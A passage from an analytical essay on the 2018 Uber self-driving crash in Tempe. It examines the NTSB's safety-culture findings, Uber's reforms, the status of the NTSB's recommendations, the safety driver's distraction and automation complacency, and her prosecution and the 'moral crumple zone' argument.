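Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager who worked solely on the risks of road testing. The head of operations was also responsible for managing those risks but had no experience in safety management.

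### The NTSB's case for an "inadequate safety culture"

The NTSB concluded from these facts that Uber had an inadequate safety culture. Safety culture is the shared values, habits and competence that shape how an organisation handles risk. The NTSB compared Uber's practices with a safety management system, a formal, organisation-wide method of finding, controlling and reviewing risks. Such a system has four parts: safety policies, risk management, continual checks that the protections work, and training and communication. The NTSB found weaknesses in all four and concluded that they had helped create the conditions for the driver's long distraction.

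The case is strongest on risk management. Safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained its drivers for this with motorised dummies on a closed course. Its cars had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Yet its software did not account for such crossings. Anyone responsible for comparing the hazards on the route with the limits of the software should have noticed this.

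The lack of video checks is also directly relevant to the crash, because Uber was relying on the driver to make up for those limits. Regular checks might have deterred her from using her phone, and might have caught her earlier if she had used it on previous trips.

Uber's policy called for drug tests before hiring, at random, on suspicion and after a crash, but the driver never had one. Her supervisor came to the scene on the night of the crash and did not ask for a test. The NTSB treated the lack of testing as a sign of poor commitment to safety, but it ruled out impairment as a factor. A police expert had examined the driver at the scene and found no grounds for testing her. The missing tests show that Uber did not enforce its own rules. There is no evidence that they contributed to Herzberg's death, though the lack of a second person in the car may well have.

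Two other failings also have little connection to the crash. Uber had no fatigue management programme, but investigators found no sign that the driver was tired. Uber also had not asked drivers to sign a separate phone policy, but the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that this driver knew about the ban on phone use.

"Inadequate safety culture" is best understood as a description of a pattern in the individual failings, not as another cause. Miller's email makes the NTSB's conclusion more convincing because he urged executives to work on "establishing a culture rooted in safety" before the crash, and such a pattern is easy to see in any company's paperwork after a death.

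### How Uber resumed testing

Uber halted its road tests everywhere the day after the crash. A week later, Governor Ducey told Arizona's transportation department to suspend the company's permission to test there, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. It reviewed its own practices and commissioned an outside review, which recommended unannounced checks on drivers, senior managers for safety and training, and a safety management system.

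Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh on 20 December 2018, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, and the one in the passenger seat now had to watch the road as well as take notes. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time behind the wheel to four hours a shift.

A new safety department, independent of the development teams, took over driver training. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop because of a safety concern. Several of these changes resemble Miller's proposals, but Uber has not said it made them because of his email.

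The NTSB wrote that the reforms "begin" to address the failings. Uber expected to have its full safety management system in place by 2024, but it sold the unit to Aurora before then.

Pennsylvania had no guidance for self-driving tests when Uber was testing in Pittsburgh before the crash. It published its first in July 2018, before Uber returned. Members of the state's task force told the NTSB that the Tempe crash and Uber's methods had significantly influenced the guidance. Developers testing above 25 mph had to put a second person in the front of the car or give a lone driver extra training.

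Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six developers testing in Pennsylvania, including Uber, applied. The state asked each of them for more information before approving the application.

### What happened to the NTSB's recommendations

The NTSB wanted changes well beyond Uber. Sumwalt (2019), then the agency's chairman, told the Senate in *Highly Automated Vehicles* that he was still concerned about safety culture at the many other companies running similar tests. The NTSB made six recommendations, including one to the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents state licensing and vehicle officials. The table gives their status, from the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* (updated in April 2026), and their closing dates, from its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

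| Recipient | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require safety reports from companies testing on public roads | Open, unacceptable response |
| NHTSA | Evaluate the reports, including how companies keep drivers attentive | Open, unacceptable response |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing risks | Open, awaiting response |
| Arizona | Have experts review applications before granting permits | Open, awaiting response |
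| AAMVA | Tell states about the crash and encourage them to adopt similar rules | Closed December 2020 |
| Uber | Complete its safety management system | Closed April 2024 |

NHTSA had already told the Senate in November 2019 that it would set standards once the technology had been proven and tested, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Committee Looks at Federal Roles in AV Safety*. That approach does little to protect people who share the road with test vehicles. In a letter to Sumwalt the following March, NHTSA (2020) declined to make the reports mandatory. It argued that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure would improve transparency and safety fastest.

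The lack of agreed measures makes it hard to judge whether a car's software is safe enough, but it is a weaker reason not to ask whether a company checks that its drivers are watching the road. Jennifer Homendy, an NTSB board member, wanted a requirement. She said there was "a big difference" between "should" and "shall", according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*.

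Ducey's spokesman said Arizona would review the recommendations, Arizona Public Radio (2019) reported. More than six years later, the NTSB still listed them as awaiting a response.

The NTSB's recommendation to Uber had a better outcome. In an interview Aurora published with Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, the interviewer said that the NTSB had recently closed the recommendation as "Exceeds Recommended Action", a rare rating. Sumwalt left that post in 2021, so the 2024 closing date may reflect a later update to the NTSB's records.

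As of April 2026, the NTSB reported that federal rules still did not require companies to manage the risks of self-driving tests on public roads. NHTSA does require companies to report certain crashes, and it can investigate incidents and oversee recalls. In 2026, AAMVA supported extending the crash reporting. Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles during a 14-month NHTSA investigation of 22 incidents, over a software fault that affected how the vehicles detected barriers such as gates and chains, according to Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025). NHTSA can use these powers to get a fault corrected once it has appeared on the road, but the NTSB had asked for a review of each company's precautions while the company was testing.

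Industry standards cover some of the gap, but they are voluntary unless a regulator adopts them. The engineering body SAE published guidelines on training and supervising safety drivers in March 2015, three years before the crash. UL 4600, a standard published in 2020, sets out how a developer should build a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a self-driving vehicle is safe. But it focuses on finished vehicles, and the NTSB did not expect it to give comprehensive guidance for testing unfinished ones like Uber's.

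## The safety driver: cabin video, research on attention and the criminal case

The safety driver in the Tempe car was Rafaela Vasquez, then 44. She had worked for Uber since June 2017 and had completed the Tempe loop 73 times with the automated driving system in control. On the night of the crash she was alone in the car, and its driver-facing camera recorded her throughout the trip.

### What the cabin video recorded

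About 15 minutes before setting off, Vasquez took a phone from a backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet and out of the camera's view. The car then spent almost 39 minutes on public roads and was moving for 31.5 of them. The NTSB timed her glances and found that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the console.

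Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first loop, about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same section of North Mill Avenue. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The final glance began 6 seconds before impact, just before the car's sensors first detected Elaine Herzberg. It lasted about 5 seconds, while the car travelled more than 300 feet.

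These timings are the most reliable evidence about Vasquez because they do not depend on anyone's memory. But the phone was outside the camera's view, so the video shows the direction of her gaze but not what she was looking at.

### Watching or listening

Vasquez told NTSB investigators that she had been using the car's tablet moments before the crash, but its data show that she had last used it 19 minutes earlier, after briefly taking over from the automated driving system. She also said that her personal phone was in her purse and her company phone was on the passenger seat.

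Tempe police obtained records from streaming companies showing that the safety driver's Hulu account had streamed *The Voice* continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The crash happened at 9:58. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, argued in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* (2021) that she was listening to the programme, not watching it. They said her personal phone, in a gold case, was on the passenger seat and playing the sound over the car's Bluetooth connection, which Uber allowed. They said the phone by her knee, in a black case, was her work phone, and she was using it to follow messages that Uber required drivers to monitor on Slack, a workplace chat service.

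Some of the police evidence supports this. Police found Hulu on the gold phone, while the only media app they found on the black one was YouTube. According to the lawyers, the video shows Vasquez putting the black phone by her knee before the trip and picking up the gold one from the direction of the passenger seat after the crash. Kratter and Morrison (2022), in *Demand For Dismissal*, complained that prosecutors never rebutted this analysis and merely called it an "alternative account" that she could present at trial. A detective told the grand jury that Vasquez sometimes smiled or laughed while looking down, but she could have done that while listening.

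The explanation also has serious weaknesses. It conflicts with what Vasquez first told investigators about the tablet and both phones. Her lawyers produced no record of the messages she was supposedly reading, and said the police's software could not detect Slack messages at the time. The NTSB did not mention Slack among the drivers' duties, and Uber's policy banned phone use.

No court has decided which account is right. Her eyes were off the road in both, but she would deserve much less blame if she was reading messages on her employer's orders than if she was watching television.

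### What an attentive driver could have seen

In the dashcam video that police released, Herzberg appears only about two seconds before impact, with her shoes visible first. After watching the car's videos, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said the collision would have been difficult for a human or a computer to avoid because Herzberg "came from the shadows".

The video made the road look darker than it was. The NTSB attributed this to the night-time conditions and the resolution and quality of the camera's lens. Its investigators visited the crash site at the same hour in the following days and could see considerably better than the video suggested. Five of the six streetlights nearby were working when police arrived.

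On 22 March, four days after the crash, Tempe police tested visibility under the same lighting. An officer of about Herzberg's height, dressed in similar dark clothes, stood with a bicycle at several points along her likely path. Another officer drove the car that had hit Herzberg towards the first at 5 mph, and reported seeing the first officer from 637 feet away, at the edge of the road by the median. This is good evidence that there was enough light, but the officer driving was moving slowly and knew what to look for. Kratter and Morrison also objected that Herzberg would have been at least 10 feet further back, behind vegetation, when the car was that far away. The NTSB found that nothing blocked the view during the last 5.6 seconds.

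The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds in which to start braking fully and still stop in time. The lower figure allows for the bend before the crash site. Drivers on a bend do not usually look outside their lane, so Vasquez might reasonably have missed Herzberg until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before impact. The agency calculated that she would then have had 1.9 seconds to start braking, or 3.5 seconds if she had seen Herzberg when the sensors did.

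That estimate is probably too strict. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the car's stopping time, 2.1 seconds, from the time left before impact, but a braking car travels less far in that time than one at full speed. At the maximum braking police measured, a car doing about 45 mph stops in roughly 73 feet. From 243 feet away, the driver would therefore have 170 feet, or about 2.6 seconds, before needing to brake.

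Tempe police assumed that a typical driver would notice Herzberg from only 143 feet away. A detective told the grand jury that an average driver could still have stopped. According to Kratter and Morrison, he said he had used the slowest published reaction time, 1.25 seconds, but his conclusion relied on 0.5 seconds. With a reaction time of 1.25 seconds, his own calculations showed the car hitting Herzberg at 12 mph.

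If so, he misled the grand jury, but the error helps Vasquez less than her lawyers suggested, because an impact at 12 mph would have been far less dangerous than the actual one at 39 mph. The lawyers also argued that using the NTSB's 243 feet would have changed the result. That change would have favoured the prosecution, since even with a reaction time of 1.25 seconds, a driver would have stopped nearly 90 feet short of the point of impact.

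Visual Expert raised a better objection, criticising the police for ignoring evidence that people perform worse when supervising a self-driving car than when driving an ordinary one. Vasquez might therefore have needed longer to react than a normal driver, even if she had been looking ahead. The NTSB concluded only that an attentive safety driver would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

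### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is a person's poor monitoring of an automated system, typically because the system seldom fails. The NTSB cited experiments on simulated industrial monitoring (1993) and air traffic control (2001), along with studies of aviation crashes and the 1995 grounding of a passenger ship. In this research, people were less complacent when the task was simple, and they missed more failures when failures were rare, so making a system more reliable can make people worse at monitoring it. The agency had also found overreliance on automation in two earlier crashes involving driver-assistance systems, in Florida in 2016 and California in January 2018.

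The theory fits the last 19 minutes before the crash, when the car drove without needing Vasquez's help. It fits Uber's testing as a whole less well, because internal documents suggested that drivers had to take over every few miles. But a driver who has corrected many small mistakes may think a serious one unlikely. Kratter and Morrison said Uber had also told its drivers that Volvo's emergency braking was always on. If Vasquez believed that, she had another reason to think looking away was safe.

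Uber may have been warned directly about the problem. After the crash, one of its technical programme managers spoke to a Tempe detective for 48 minutes. In Kratter and Morrison's summary of the call, he said he had proposed ways to prevent driver inattention two years before the crash and that Uber had rejected them. He also said other safety drivers had fallen asleep. The lawyers had reason to pick the parts of the call most damaging to Uber, but these claims are consistent with the NTSB's finding that Uber did not adequately recognise the risk.

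Putting on a television programme was arguably a deliberate breach of the rules rather than a lapse of attention. The stream started about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that trip cannot explain it. The NTSB described the 26.5-second look as "deliberate engagement in visual distraction", but it also called the driver's prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency.

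Both descriptions can be true. After 73 loops, Vasquez may have come to feel that looking away was safe and then chosen to do it. The research the NTSB cited is about how well people detect failures, and does not establish that supervising a machine leads people to start watching a show. Complacency better explains why the choice seemed safe, and why Uber, which had already caught 18 drivers using phones, should have expected some drivers to make it.

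Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, took a similar view in a statement he added to the NTSB report. He attributed Vasquez's breach of the phone ban to her 73 successful trips. He also accused Uber's managers of complacency, saying they had removed the second person from the car partly because "everything was going so well", which is hard to believe given the documents on how often drivers had to intervene.

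### The NTSB's probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was visually distracted by her personal phone throughout the trip. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing its drivers ineffectively and doing too little to counter their complacency, and it attributed these failures to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also found that Herzberg had contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and that Arizona's transportation department had contributed by not overseeing testing sufficiently.

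Kratter and Morrison claimed that Vasquez's conduct "barely cracked" the NTSB's top ten concerns, because it came ninth and tenth in the list of findings. But nothing in the NTSB report suggests that the findings are in order of importance, and its statement of probable cause begins with her conduct. Visual Expert made a stronger criticism, that the agency had emphasised how badly people supervise self-driving cars and then blamed the supervisor anyway. The NTSB named her inattention as the cause and Uber's failure to prepare for it as a contributing factor, though an investigator could reasonably have given them equal weight.

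Herzberg's impairment is less certain than the NTSB's statement of probable cause implies. Elsewhere, the NTSB wrote only that drug use had "possibly" affected her perception and judgment. Tests found methamphetamine in her blood, at about ten times a therapeutic dose according to Landsberg. She looked towards the car about a second before it hit her. Vasquez's lawyers said her bicycle had no front headlight, but in the video a small one appears to be on, pointing across the road and barely visible from the car.

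Arizona law required Herzberg to give way to vehicles because she was outside a crosswalk. It also required drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian.

### Why Uber faced no charges

The NTSB does not assign legal blame, so it can list every failure that contributed to a death, whether or not the failure was illegal. Federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. A prosecutor, by contrast, has to prove every element of a particular crime against a particular defendant beyond reasonable doubt. Uber's safety culture could therefore have contributed to Herzberg's death without making the company guilty of a crime.

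Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, handed the case to Yavapai County because their office had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her office did not explain why, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted, so the decision is little help in judging Uber's conduct.

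Polk sent the case back to Maricopa County to consider other charges, because clearing Uber had removed the conflict of interest. She also thought the collision video was probably misleading and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, ten days after the crash. Kratter and Morrison suspected that the company wanted to avoid disclosing evidence in a lawsuit. That is plausible, but they offered no proof.

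The family also brought a claim against Tempe. The median where Herzberg started to cross had an X-shaped brick pattern that looked like a footpath, despite signs against crossing there. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks and added more signs, according to the NTSB.

### The case against Vasquez

In August 2020, a Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison, according to ABC15. The charge required a "gross deviation" from the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation.

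Kratter and Morrison asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury, which had never heard about automation complacency or Uber's removal of the second person. They argued that the jurors should have compared Vasquez with someone supervising an automated car, not with an ordinary driver. That seems fair. They also argued that if distraction is a typical effect of automation, it cannot be a gross deviation. This goes too far, because common behaviour, such as texting at the wheel, can still be very careless.

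The lawyers had a stronger argument when they disputed the detective's description of the crash site as a "high pedestrian area". A 24-hour count by the city found only 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists, on a day when a nearby concert probably raised the numbers. They also said that Vasquez had never encountered a jaywalker on her 73 loops, although she had told the NTSB that she routinely encountered them while working in Uber's test cars.

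Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023, before the case reached trial, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. If she completed it, the court could reclassify the offence as a misdemeanour. Morrison had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He said a crash was bound to happen eventually because Uber had not put a second employee in the car. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

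### A moral crumple zone?

The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure in an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in Elish's analogy the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

Vasquez did not design the software that failed to recognise Herzberg, and it gave her almost no warning. Uber decided that she should work alone. Yet the courts convicted her, while prosecutors charged neither Uber nor any of its managers. Kratter and Morrison quoted an unnamed Uber engineer who had told a journalist that the company blamed Herzberg and Vasquez "even though we all knew Perception was broken". Perception was the software that identified objects.

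But Uber paid Vasquez to catch the software's mistakes, and she could have stopped the car at any moment by braking. She had little control over the system's design or her working conditions, but she could largely control whether she was watching the road. Her case shows how the person nearest the controls can be blamed, but it is a poor example of someone being blamed for an event they could not have prevented. She would fit Elish's description much better if her lawyers were right about the work phone, because she would have been blamed for following Uber's instructions.
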